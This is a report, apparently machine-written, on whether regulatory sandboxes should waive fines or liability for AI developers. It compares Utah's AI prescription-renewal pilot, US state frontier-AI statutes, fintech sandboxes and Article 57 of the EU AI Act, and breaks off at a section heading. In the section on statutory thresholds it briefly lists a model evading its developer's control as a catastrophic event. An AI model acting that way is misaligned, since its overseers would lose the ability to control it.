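# Whether Regulatory Sandboxes Should Relieve AI Developers of Fines or Liability for Systemic and Catastrophic Risks

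## What relief a sandbox can give, and which harms are in question

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a product for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision and on agreed terms, when the ordinary rules would forbid the test or make it risky. Usually the company also gets some protection from the legal consequences of breaking a rule or causing an accident. For artificial intelligence, that protection is the contentious part. Leniency that seems sensible for a program that books appointments may seem reckless for a model that could help someone build a weapon. The question is whether a sandbox should relieve AI developers of fines, or of liability to the people they injure, when the possible harm is very large.

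Utah is trying such a bargain on a small scale. In January 2026 the state signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI software renews prescriptions. Patients can ask the software for another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the trial, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software may not issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change a treatment plan. In the opening phase, a licensed practitioner must authorise every request. About three months in, the Office had heard of no serious safety incidents, though outside testers who deliberately attacked the system had found potential vulnerabilities.

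None of this would be lawful without the sandbox. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) explained that state and federal law do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the state requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. Because a state cannot waive federal law, the trial also depends on the agency not changing its position. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in a letter to the state in April, but the state continued. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI.

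Utah lifted a prohibition for Doctronic but did not shield the company from lawsuits. Their contract is public, though its heading still reads "draft". Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relaxes only the rules in an attached schedule. It "does not waive or modify any legal remedies" of people whom the software harms, whether they are users or not. Doctronic also agrees to cover any losses that the state's AI office and licensing division suffer because of the trial.

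### Fines and damages

A company can owe the state a fine for breaking a rule even if nobody was harmed. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which covers developers of the most powerful AI models, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish a required safety document, failing to report a serious incident, and departing from the developer's own published safety framework. A large developer that reports an incident a week late can therefore owe a fine even if the incident injured no one. Illinois has adopted the same maximum fines, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

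Damages are money that a company pays to a person it has injured, and no one can claim them until there is an injury. The RAISE Act gives individuals no right to sue over violations of the Act, but it does not affect any rights they have under other law. A New Yorker injured by an AI model would therefore sue under the ordinary law of accidents or defective products, whatever the attorney general decides about a fine.

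Fines and liability also differ greatly in size. A $3 million fine is 0.3% of the $1 billion in property damage that the same statute uses as one threshold for catastrophe, and only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can incur it. Repeated violations could raise the total, but a lawsuit is still the greater threat to a company of that size, so a sandbox that waived only fines like these would provide fairly little relief.

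### Four kinds of relief

A sandbox can offer four forms of relief, which can look much alike to the company but look very different to a person injured by the trial.

| Kind of relief | What the company escapes | What an injured person can still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Waiving the fine | The penalty for a breach; the rule stays in force | Full damages, with the breach as evidence |
| Waiving the rule itself | The duty, for as long as the trial lasts | Full damages, but with no breach of that rule to point to |
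| Delaying payment to victims | Paying compensation straight away | The same sum later, if the company can still pay |
| Removing the victim's claim | Compensation, in whole or above a cap | Nothing, or nothing above the cap |

Article 57(12) of the European Union's AI Act exempts sandbox participants from administrative fines if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the regulator's guidance in good faith, but they remain liable for damage to third parties (current text at ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*). This is a safe harbour, which protects those who meet stated conditions from penalties or lawsuits. Safe harbours also exist outside sandboxes. The RAISE Act has a small one that exempts statements a developer made reasonably and in good faith from its ban on misleading statements.

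Doctronic received a waiver of the rule, but Utah's statute also permits agreements on other terms. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* lists possible terms that include civil fines, cure periods (time to correct a breach before any penalty) and restitution (money a company must return or pay to users). The state and the company can therefore negotiate over payments to users.

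Removing the claim is the most drastic option, and a cap on liability removes part of it. US law, for example, caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that such a cap does not limit the harm.

In this report, enforcement relief means a promise by public authorities to waive, reduce or delay penalties. Liability relief means a rule that removes, caps or delays the compensation an injured person can claim.

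### Why a broken rule matters to the person suing

Whether an injured person wins damages depends on the kind of liability. Under fault liability, the injured person must prove that the company was at least careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts have long applied strict liability to blasting with explosives and keeping wild animals.

Proving carelessness requires a standard for what careful people do. American courts often start from industry custom, Kierans and colleagues explain, but they can require more. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat at fault for carrying no working radio receiver, even though going without one was common practice. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost for lack of it. Kierans and colleagues infer that even voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency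 NIST, may already carry legal weight, because a court can treat them as a description of reasonable practice.

A binding safety rule helps the claimant even more. In many US states, courts treat the breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself if the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of accident that occurred. In other states, the breach is evidence for the jury to weigh. Either way, the claimant no longer has to establish from scratch what a reasonable AI company would have done, though she still has to prove that the breach caused her injury.

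Waiving a rule and waiving the fine for breaking it affect an injured patient's lawsuit differently. Suppose an AI prescriber renews a drug that the patient should have stopped taking. If the state had only promised not to fine the company, the patient's lawyer could argue that the company broke the law that reserves prescribing for licensed humans. Once the state has waived that law, the argument is gone, or at least much weaker. The lawyer would have to rely on ordinary standards of medical care and on the safety protocol that Doctronic promised to follow, which may well be enough. The company might answer that it did what the regulator allowed, and the patient could reply that under the agreement the relief is not an endorsement or approval by the state. But the waiver still weakens the patient's case, and nobody would notice this from reading the clause that preserves her legal remedies.

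Under strict liability, the patient would have to prove that the software caused her injury, and it would hardly matter which rules were in force.

### Deterrence and compensation

Liability gives companies a reason to take care beforehand (deterrence) and provides money to victims afterwards (compensation). Fines serve only deterrence, since the money goes to the state. Damages serve both purposes, but only up to the amount the company can pay.

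The argument for waiving fines in a sandbox is that supervision can partly replace deterrence. Utah receives a monthly report from Doctronic, along with user complaints and any bad health outcomes the company learns of, and can end the agreement at any time for any reason. A regulator that can watch a trial this closely has less need to threaten penalties, and a company that fears a penalty for every slip may report fewer slips. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the regulator understanding what it reads and on the trial going wrong slowly enough for somebody to stop it.

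Supervision does not compensate anyone, though. A regulator who halts a trial the day after an injury may prevent the next injury, but the first victim still has a hospital bill. If the law also removes her claim, she bears the loss herself unless the state or a fund compensates her. Defenders of liability relief make a serious argument that the threat of lawsuits can stop a useful trial from starting, depriving the people it would have helped. A patient who runs out of medicine because no clinic answered the phone has also been harmed, and will probably have no one to sue. The strength of this argument depends on the kind of harm the trial might do.

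### Scale, irreversibility and outsiders

People who argue about "catastrophic" AI harm often conflate three properties that can occur separately. The first is scale, meaning the number of people hurt or the amount of money lost. The second is irreversibility, meaning that nothing done afterwards can restore what the victims had. The third is harm to outsiders, meaning people who neither take part in the trial nor use the product.

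A patient in the Utah trial might suffer permanent kidney damage from a drug that the software should not have renewed. The harm would be irreversible but confined to one person, a user who had to acknowledge a disclosure about the AI before the software would handle the request. Ordinary law copes tolerably with such a case because there is one claimant, one defendant, and a sum that a company or its insurer can plausibly pay.

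Suppose a company tests a powerful general-purpose model in a sandbox, and one of the testers uses it to engineer a pathogen that spreads and kills thousands of people, hardly any of whom had heard of the trial. This case has all three properties, and each undermines a different part of the sandbox bargain. The company cannot pay what it owes for harm on this scale. Because the deaths are irreversible, a cure period is useless, and even full payment would poorly compensate the families. The victims were outsiders, so nobody can claim that they accepted the risk in return for some benefit.

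Sandbox rules rely on consent. Utah's disclosures go to users. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which sets out the AI Act's definitions, defines the "subject" who gives informed consent to a real-world test as a person who participates in it. A passer-by harmed by the test has not consented to it. She also has no contract with the developer and may never learn that a trial was under way, so her claim is harder to bring even where the law fully preserves it.

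### What the statutes count as systemic or catastrophic

Legislatures have drawn their own lines around very large harms. In the AI Act the term is systemic risk. Article 3(65) limits it to risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", with a significant effect on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", the chain of businesses that build on a model and pass it along. The definition contains no number of deaths and no sum of money. It came through the July 2026 amendments to the Act unchanged, as the September copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu shows. (Financial regulators use the same phrase for a threat to the financial system as a whole, which is a different idea.)

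High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. Kierans and colleagues note that the Act presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. They also stress that systemic risk differs from the risk of the Act's "high-risk" systems, which comes from how a system is used. A program that ranks job candidates is high-risk because of what it does, but the model underneath it may carry systemic risk regardless of its use. Sandboxes are therefore an awkward fit for systemic risk, because Article 3(55) describes an AI sandbox as a place for testing AI systems, whereas systemic risk attaches to models.

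California, New York and Illinois use numerical thresholds for catastrophic risk in their laws on "frontier" models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three together as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's came first, and its full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act has the same thresholds and specifies that a fall in share value is not property damage. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence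 Safety Measures Act*, also has these thresholds, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the law signed in July 2026 closely tracks the other two.

The numbers are only half of the test. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
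- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The list leaves out many harms. If an AI prescriber made the same dosing mistake for ten thousand patients, it could kill far more than 50 people and still fall outside all three statutes, because the mistake doesn't involve a weapon, a murder or an escape. A cyberattack that did $1.1 billion of repairable damage would qualify, even if all the damage was to the developer's own customers.

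The American state thresholds measure the scale of harm from certain kinds of event. They don't depend on whether the harm is irreversible or falls on outsiders. The AI Act's separate definition of a "serious incident" does mention irreversibility, but only for disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent being tested in a sandbox killed 40 bystanders and did little other damage, that would not count as a catastrophe under the state definitions. A sandbox that withheld liability relief only above the state thresholds could then leave the victims' families with no one to sue.

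## Fintech sandboxes: where the relief came from and which harms it was built for

Regulatory sandboxes began in financial technology (fintech), where a failed product usually costs people money rather than harming their health. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, traces the idea to Sir Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials of medicines. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, published its plan for a sandbox in November 2015 and opened it the next year. Other regulators soon copied it. By 2024, Ahern had identified fintech sandboxes in 19 of the 27 EU countries. The EU also adapted the model for its AI Act.

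Four early schemes limited losses in quite different ways.

| Scheme | Who could be hurt | What the scheme capped | Who paid for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's FCA | Customers in the test | The scale of each test, case by case | The company, with an industry-funded compensation scheme behind it for many products |
| US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (no-action letters) | Borrowers, and applicants refused a loan | Neither customers nor sums | The company, if customers or states sued |
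| Arizona | Customers, mostly state residents | Customers and transaction sizes, by statute | The company |
| Singapore | Customers in the test | Limits agreed for each test | The company, before it left the sandbox |

### The British design

The FCA's plan, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), starts with the problem of delay. The FCA estimated that uncertainty about the rules can lengthen a product's route to market by about a third and lower a young company's valuation by about 15%. Both figures came from medical technology and drug development rather than finance.

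A company without a licence could get a restricted authorisation that covered only its test. Companies that already had a licence worried more about later action by the FCA, and the plan offered them three tools. With individual guidance, the FCA explains how it reads a rule in a particular test and will not act against a company that follows the explanation. In a no-enforcement-action letter, the FCA promises not to penalise the company for the test as long as it keeps to the agreed conditions. With a waiver, the FCA lifts or changes a rule that the test would otherwise break.

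The FCA's no-action letter offers less relief than its name suggests. The FCA would issue one only if it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke no rules, and it kept the right to close the test. The letter therefore mainly protects a company against the regulator changing its mind. Only a waiver permits something that would otherwise be a breach, and the FCA could not waive rules that came from EU law.

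None of these tools cancelled what a company owed its customers. The FCA wrote that a letter "does not limit businesses' liability towards their customers". But in an appendix it conceded that letters, guidance and waivers might all make it harder to sue for breach of a statutory duty. A waiver could also narrow a customer's access to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers when a firm fails. The scheme would then pay only if the company had also broken the general law, for example through negligence or misrepresentation. The FCA, which built the first sandbox, therefore already knew of the problem that Utah's waiver creates for an injured Doctronic patient.

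The FCA considered four ways to protect customers:

- accept only customers who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial;
- agree on disclosure and compensation separately for each test;
- leave customers with their ordinary rights, including complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service and claims on the compensation scheme;
- make the company cover every loss, including investment losses, and show beforehand that it had the money.

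The FCA preferred to decide how to protect customers separately for each test. Compulsory compensation would have protected them best, but the FCA thought only large companies could afford it, and it had a legal duty to promote competition. It also worried that customers with nothing to lose would behave unnaturally and distort the results. It was even willing to consider running tests on customers without their knowledge if the safeguards were good enough.

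The FCA did not generally require companies to prove they could pay for losses, because that would have kept small companies out. This is defensible for a small test of a payment app. The ombudsman and the compensation scheme still protected many customers, and a company that could not cover every conceivable loss could probably cover the likely ones. But when the possible loss is enormous, proof that the company can pay is the safeguard that matters most.

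The plan required tests to stay small enough not to endanger the financial system, but it set no fixed number of customers and left the rest to negotiation. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, a review of the first year, gives examples of the safeguards used: extra capital, deliberate attempts to break into a company's systems, and a qualified adviser's check on automated financial advice. In one test that CMS Law-Now described, customers received an automated report immediately, but the company told them not to act on it until a second notice arrived. Bad advice costs customers nothing until they follow it. A safeguard like this is cheap, but it works only if there is time between the software's mistake and the harm.

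### Upstart and the American no-action letters

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) developed a similar promise at about the same time. In a no-action letter, it promises not to bring supervisory or enforcement action against a company over a product described in the letter. States and private plaintiffs can still sue. The CFPB said in a policy statement in the Federal Register (2025) that a letter "cannot bind, and never could bind" them.

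In 2017, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sent a letter to Upstart, whose AI software helps banks decide who gets a loan. The CFPB promised not to enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, over Upstart's model. It extended the letter in November 2020, and Upstart went public the following month. In 2021, the company originated 1.3 million loans for partner banks, worth $11.8 billion in total, so by then the letter no longer covered a small trial.

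Several nonprofits objected that the model used applicants' education, including which university they had attended. Upstart agreed to an independent monitor, who found "statistically and practically significant" disparities in approvals that disadvantaged Black applicants. The monitor and Upstart then could not agree on how to assess compliance with the Act, and the monitor ended the arrangement. The disparities alone do not show whether Upstart broke the law.

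If the model did treat applicants unfairly, the victims were people it rejected. A count of borrowers would have missed them, and most could not have known how the model had scored them. The letter left them free to sue, but they would first have had to suspect unfair treatment. The CFPB had promised not to take enforcement action, yet enforcement by a public agency matters most in cases like this, where individual victims cannot see the pattern.

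The letter ended in June 2022 because Upstart wanted to make substantial changes to its model and the CFPB did not have enough time to review them. Upstart asked to give up the letter so that it could proceed with the changes. A supervisor of any frequently updated software could face the same difficulty.

This history is not neutral, because it comes from the CFPB under Rohit Chopra, who had ended the earlier programme and was explaining why its replacement would be stricter. The finding about disparities, however, came from the monitor.

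The CFPB's separate sandbox offered more than the letters did. Its approvals let companies rely on safe harbours in certain statutes, according to a summary on Mondaq. These safe harbours, in the federal laws on loan disclosures, equal credit and electronic transfers, can protect a company that follows an official approval in good faith, even from a customer's lawsuit. This liability relief covers only claims under those laws. Payactiv, which advances workers part of their pay, held one of these approvals. The CFPB found evidence that the company was presenting the approval as an endorsement in its marketing, and said it was considering terminating it. Payactiv then asked to end the approval.

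The CFPB issued both policies in 2019 and let them expire on 30 September 2022. ICBA (2022), a community bank trade association that had supported them, reported that the agency thought they had failed to promote innovation that helped consumers. In January 2025 the CFPB revived the letters and, in its *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), the sandbox. The new letters would expire after two years and lapse automatically if the product changed materially. The CFPB would no longer issue a letter on a topic to only one company, and recipients could not advertise their letters. If the agency ended a letter early, it would generally not penalise past conduct unless the company had failed to comply in good faith and this had harmed consumers. The new policy still did not limit the number of customers.

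Four months later, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both policies. Its 12 May notice in the Federal Register (2025) called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Strategic Plan FY 2026* (2026), published in April, mentions neither the letters nor the sandbox. In May 2026 President Trump ordered financial regulators to look for rules they could update to help fintech companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Integrates Financial Technology Innovation into Regulatory Frameworks* (2026). The order covers the CFPB, the National Law Review noted. PYMNTS's *Federal Regulators Reach Deadline to Identify FinTech Barriers* (2026) gave the deadline for the reviews as 17 August.

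The CFPB also announced in the May 2025 notice that it was limiting its enforcement to what statutes require. A no-action letter is of little use to a company if the agency rarely enforces the law anyway. State attorneys general and private lawsuits then pose the greater risk, and the letters never protected against either.

### Arizona's numerical caps

Arizona created the first state fintech sandbox in 2018 and set limits on it by statute. The Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Welcome To Arizona's Regulatory Sandbox* explains that a company can test a product there without the full state licence it might otherwise need. Under the Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope*, a test may normally involve no more than 10,000 consumers, and a single consumer loan may not exceed $15,000. *Arizona Becomes First State to Establish FinTech Sandbox*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market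 think tank, adds that a company may serve up to 17,500 people if it shows adequate capital and risk management. It also reports a $50,000 cap on total lending to any one person.

Money transfers have lower limits. The Arizona Department of Insurance and Financial Institutions lists them as $2,500 per transaction and $25,000 in total per consumer, although a LexBlog summary gives $500 for a single transfer.

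As a rough worst case, if 10,000 customers each sent the full $25,000 and the company lost it all, they would lose $250 million. That is a quarter of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws on frontier AI. Such a loss is very unlikely, because most transfers would have arrived long before the company failed, and only the money still in transit would be at risk. Borrowers have less to fear from a lender's collapse because they already have the money. They mostly risk unfair interest, fees and damage to their credit records.

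Arizona's Consumer Fraud Act continues to apply during a test. Before serving anyone, a company must disclose that it is operating under the sandbox and, if applicable, that it has no general licence, according to Justia's *41-5606. Consumer protection* (2018). Its application must also include a plan to protect consumers if the test fails, under the Arizona Legislature's *41-5603. Application process and requirements; fee*. But a plan does not guarantee that there will be money to compensate customers, who may recover little if a start-up collapses. In that case, the caps also limit the loss that goes unpaid.

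### Singapore's condition on failure

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its sandbox guidelines in 2016. The guidelines required every test to have safeguards that would contain the consequences of failure and keep the financial system as a whole safe and sound. Applicants proposed the boundaries of their own tests, with no universal cap on customers. A company had to deal with its outstanding obligations to customers before leaving the sandbox.

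The guidelines also separated rules that the authority might relax from rules that it would keep. The authority was willing to be flexible about capital, cash balances and management experience, but not about the honesty of managers, the handling of customers' money, the confidentiality of their information or the prevention of money laundering. Relaxing the capital rules can leave a company with less from which to compensate anyone it harms. Strict rules on customers' money reduce that problem, since a company that keeps the money separate can return it even if the business fails, but a person's health cannot be set aside and returned in the same way.

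### What the studies measured

Most of the evidence concerns what sandboxes do for companies. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and Merrouche, 2024) found that entering the FCA's sandbox increased the capital a company raised by about 15% and its probability of raising capital by about 50%. Entry also improved survival and increased patenting. The economists attributed these effects to investors knowing more about companies that had been through the sandbox, and to those companies facing lower regulatory costs.

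This is decent evidence that sandboxes help companies raise money, but much weaker evidence for relief from penalties. Companies in the FCA's sandbox also got a case officer, guidance and the distinction of having been chosen, and the estimate doesn't separate the effects of these from those of any protection from enforcement. Investors may have treated admission as a mark of quality, much as observers apparently treated Upstart's letter as an endorsement. If so, a sandbox that waived no penalties might provide a good part of the same benefit.

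Ahern cites this work and a 2020 study by Goo and Heo as evidence that sandboxes are associated with more venture investment. She also notes that there is little empirical research on whether sandboxes work, and that policymakers surveyed by the World Bank had mixed views on whether sandboxes increased competition.

None of these results measures harm to customers or strain on the financial system. Capital, firm survival, patents and venture investment could all rise while customers lost their savings. The lack of a well-known disaster is mildly reassuring, but small trials would produce few disasters even under poor supervision, so their record cannot show that supervision would contain a larger danger.

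### Allen's criticism and the reply from small scale

Hilary Allen, an American law professor, was an early academic critic of sandboxes. Her *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) warned that relaxing rules to encourage innovation could weaken consumer protection and financial stability. *Sandbox Boundaries* (2020) examined fintech companies that operate across borders, where regulators competing for business have a reason to loosen their terms. Ahern sees a related tension within a single regulator, which must promote new products while policing the risks they create.

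Defenders of sandboxes answer that a small trial cannot threaten the financial system, and while the trial lasts they are almost certainly right. If a payment company with 10,000 customers fails, it seriously harms those customers but not the banking system. Even Upstart's $11.8 billion was well under 1% of American consumer credit. Small scale also leaves time to fix a fault before the product reaches everyone else.

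The reply is less convincing about what happens after the trial. Some financial dangers appear only when many people use similar products at once. A trading program may work well for a thousand customers in a calm market but worsen a crash when a million customers' programs sell together. Even a well-run small test cannot reveal that. Regulators can still use a sandbox to learn about a product, but they should not take a successful test as evidence that the product is safe however many people use it.

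### Few customers, money losses and a way to repay

A limit on the number of customers caps the total loss only if each customer can lose a limited amount and the loss does not spread. Arizona's money-transfer rules meet both conditions, so each additional customer adds at most $25,000 to the worst case. If an AI model could give expert help with a biological weapon, the first malicious user might be enough to cause the catastrophe, and a limit of even 100 users would offer little protection. A customer limit also would not protect people who aren't customers.

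Financial losses are also easier to repair than most injuries. A company that returns a customer's money with interest has usually put her roughly where she was. But a family that goes a year without its savings may lose its home, and a business refused a loan may have closed by the time anyone establishes that the refusal was unfair. Still, courts and regulators can at least calculate what a customer lost and order somebody to pay it.

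Someone must then be able to pay. A compensation scheme covered many customers in British tests, Singapore kept its rules on handling customers' money, and Arizona asked companies that wanted more than 10,000 customers to have adequate capital. These arrangements are imperfect, but they suit losses that a company or an industry can absorb.

The British and Singaporean regulators required tests to be too small, or too well contained, to harm the financial system itself, and they offered companies no relief for such harm. The fintech schemes are therefore a reasonable precedent for leniency in a limited AI trial like Utah's prescription renewals, provided that patients can still claim for physical injury. The schemes do not support excusing an AI developer from penalties or damages when a trial causes a catastrophe.

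## The EU AI Act: no fines for good faith, full liability for damage

The fintech schemes differed from country to country, but the EU's AI Act sets the same terms for AI sandboxes in all member states. Companies that act in good faith face no administrative fines but remain fully liable for damage. Every member state must have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law usually called the Digital Omnibus, postponed that deadline by a year. It also rewrote much of Article 57, which governs the sandboxes, but left the paragraphs on fines and liability, 57(12), and on stopping a dangerous trial, 57(11), unchanged.

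### The terms of the bargain

Article 57(12), in the current text on ai-act-law.eu, begins by keeping "providers and prospective providers" liable under existing EU and national law for damage that the experiment inflicts on third parties. A provider is, roughly, a company that puts an AI system on the market or into use under its own name, and a prospective provider is one that plans to. The Act does not define third parties, but since the sandbox agreement is between the company and the regulator, the term most naturally covers everyone else, including both test users and outsiders. The paragraph preserves existing claims without creating new ones, so an injured person may have a strong claim in one country and a weak one in another.

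The authorities cannot impose administrative fines for breaches of the AI Act if the company kept to its sandbox plan and the terms of participation, and followed the regulator's guidance in good faith. *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the European Commission's draft of the detailed rules for sandboxes, requires the company and the regulator to agree on a plan that states the trial's aims, its end date and the legal duties it covers. The plan must include safeguards and a procedure for reporting serious incidents only if they think the likely risks call for them. That gap matters less when the trial involves the public, because Article 60 separately requires companies to report serious incidents during real-world testing.

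None of these conditions depends on how much harm the trial does. A company that followed its plan would owe no fine under the Act even if the trial injured thousands of people. The argument for this is that the regulator approved the plan and gave the guidance, so punishing the company for following them would be unfair. But the company usually knows far more about its software than the regulator does, so the regulator may approve a plan without understanding all its risks. A company that hid a fault should fail the good-faith condition, but one that never looked for the fault would probably meet it.

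The promise covers only administrative fines. A regulator can still issue a warning or order a company to fix or withdraw a product. The Act's rules also stay in force, so someone injured in a sandbox can still argue in court that the company broke them. Utah, by contrast, lifted its prescribing rules for Doctronic. Sandboxes under other European laws may also go further than the AI Act's. EU governments agreed common principles for all kinds of sandboxes in December 2026, and The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported that these principles allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

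She may find few breaches to cite, however. Most of a provider's duties begin only when its system reaches the market, and under the Act's definitions a real-world test that meets all the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60 does not count as reaching the market. The promise about fines therefore mainly protects a company that followed the regulator's guidance but still missed a condition. The FCA's no-action letters gave much the same protection.

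For now there are even fewer fines to waive, because the Omnibus postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### What the relief is worth

The fine waiver is worth far more to large companies than to small ones, even though small companies get priority access to the sandboxes. For most breaches, Article 99 sets a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extended this rule to somewhat larger firms called small mid-caps. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €60,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks at most €300 million.

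A start-up may care more about the last part of Article 57(12), which extends the protection from fines to other laws. If the authority responsible for another law took an active part in supervising the AI system and gave guidance on complying with that law, it cannot impose administrative fines under that law either. The obvious case is data protection, where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower ceiling for small firms. Regulators must keep fines proportionate, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million should not expect to pay €20 million, but it could easily pay more than €60,000.

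Data protection authorities must be associated with any sandbox project that processes personal data, so many companies should qualify for relief from data protection fines. The authority must also have given guidance, so attending meetings is not enough. The relief covers only the laws whose authorities took part, so a company can still be fined under product safety law if the product safety authority was not involved. The European Commission's draft confirms that participants remain responsible for complying with any EU law not supervised in the sandbox.

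The Act keeps "providers and prospective providers" liable for damage, but its conditions for avoiding fines mention only "prospective providers". Read literally, this means a company that already sells AI systems could follow every instruction and still be fined. That seems unintended, since such a company can apply to the sandbox on the same terms as a newcomer.

On a more generous reading, any company testing an unreleased system is a prospective provider of that system, whatever else it sells. The doubt is then about a company testing a new version of a product already on sale. The draft rules admit such a product if it is about to undergo substantial modification. The omission may be deliberate, because a fault in that product can already reach customers, but a drafting error seems more likely. The legislators amended seven parts of Article 57 in 2026 and left the mismatch in place.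 An established provider would be wise to have the regulator confirm the relief in writing before the trial starts.

### Who may enter, and who can stop the trial

The Commission adopted the final sandbox rules on 10 November 2026. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law, reproduces the explanatory paragraphs (recitals) that precede the rules. When choosing participants, regulators are to weigh the legal difficulty a project raises, what they could learn from it, its benefit to the public, its maturity and its novelty. The recitals do not mention the size of the harm a trial could do or the applicant's ability to pay for it. Regulators may add their own criteria but must justify them.

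Some regulators will be stricter than others, and the European Parliament's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warned that companies might choose the less stringent sandboxes. They have an incentive to do so because, under the European Commission's *Article 58*, participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects across the Union. A company could therefore take guidance from the most lenient regulator in the Union and rely on it elsewhere. The final rules try to limit this with common criteria and templates, which regulators may adjust only where strictly necessary. Templates can standardise the paperwork, but small authorities would still lack engineers.

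Article 57(11) requires "adequate mitigation" of any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights found during development or testing. If no effective mitigation is possible, the regulator may temporarily or permanently suspend the test or the company's participation. It must report any suspension to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most capable models.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring *immediate* mitigation and, if that failed, a halt to testing until the company had dealt with the risk. The final Act lets regulators suspend testing but does not oblige them to, and it directs them to use their discretion to support innovation. Under the draft sandbox rules, a regulator could also suspend a project for breaching the plan, but would not have to.

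The regulator's power to halt a trial, like Utah's power to end the Doctronic agreement, works only against harm that unfolds slowly enough to be stopped. If a recruitment tool is found to reject older applicants, the regulator can halt the trial and the company can review the rejected applications. If software can do its damage in an afternoon, the regulator has little time to learn of the risk and conclude that the company cannot mitigate it.

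### Consent and reversibility

Article 60 of the Act adds more specific protections when a company tests a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox. The company must submit a test plan to the regulator, and qualified people must oversee the test. It may normally last no more than six months and can be extended once by another six. If a serious incident occurs, the company must mitigate it immediately or, failing that, suspend the test until it has done so.

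Two of the conditions are directly relevant to the kinds of harm at issue. The first is that participants must normally give informed consent. Article 61 requires the company to tell them beforehand what the test is for, how long it will last, what inconvenience it may cause and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The second, in Article 60, is that the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions "can be effectively reversed and disregarded".

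Regulators supervising a sandbox must check compliance with Article 60. Article 76 lets them relax two of its conditions: the time limit and the special protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability. It does not let them relax the requirements on consent or reversibility.

Article 60's reversibility condition is the closest the Act comes to excluding irreversible harm from trials, and it suits software that advises or decides. For example, a bank can reconsider a loan it refused on the software's recommendation. But the condition applies to the system's output, and harm can remain after the output is reversed. A doctor can disregard a bad dosing recommendation only before the patient has taken the drug. A fair reading would require someone to have time to intervene before the output takes effect, but the article does not state this explicitly.

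The Omnibus then added Article 60a, which lets member states allow real-world tests of AI in products such as cars, aircraft and, after another change in the same law, machinery. It keeps most of the conditions of Article 60, including consent, human oversight and liability for damage, but leaves out reversibility. The omission is realistic, since a car's failure to brake can't be undone. But it also means the Act now provides for tests that could irreversibly injure a pedestrian who never agreed to take part.

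Other safeguards have to make up for this. Tests under Article 60a must still comply with the safety law for the product, and member states must ensure a high level of protection for health and safety. EU law also requires liability insurance for cars, so someone can usually compensate an injured pedestrian. No general insurance requirement covers other kinds of AI trials.

### Whether the clause reaches systemic risk

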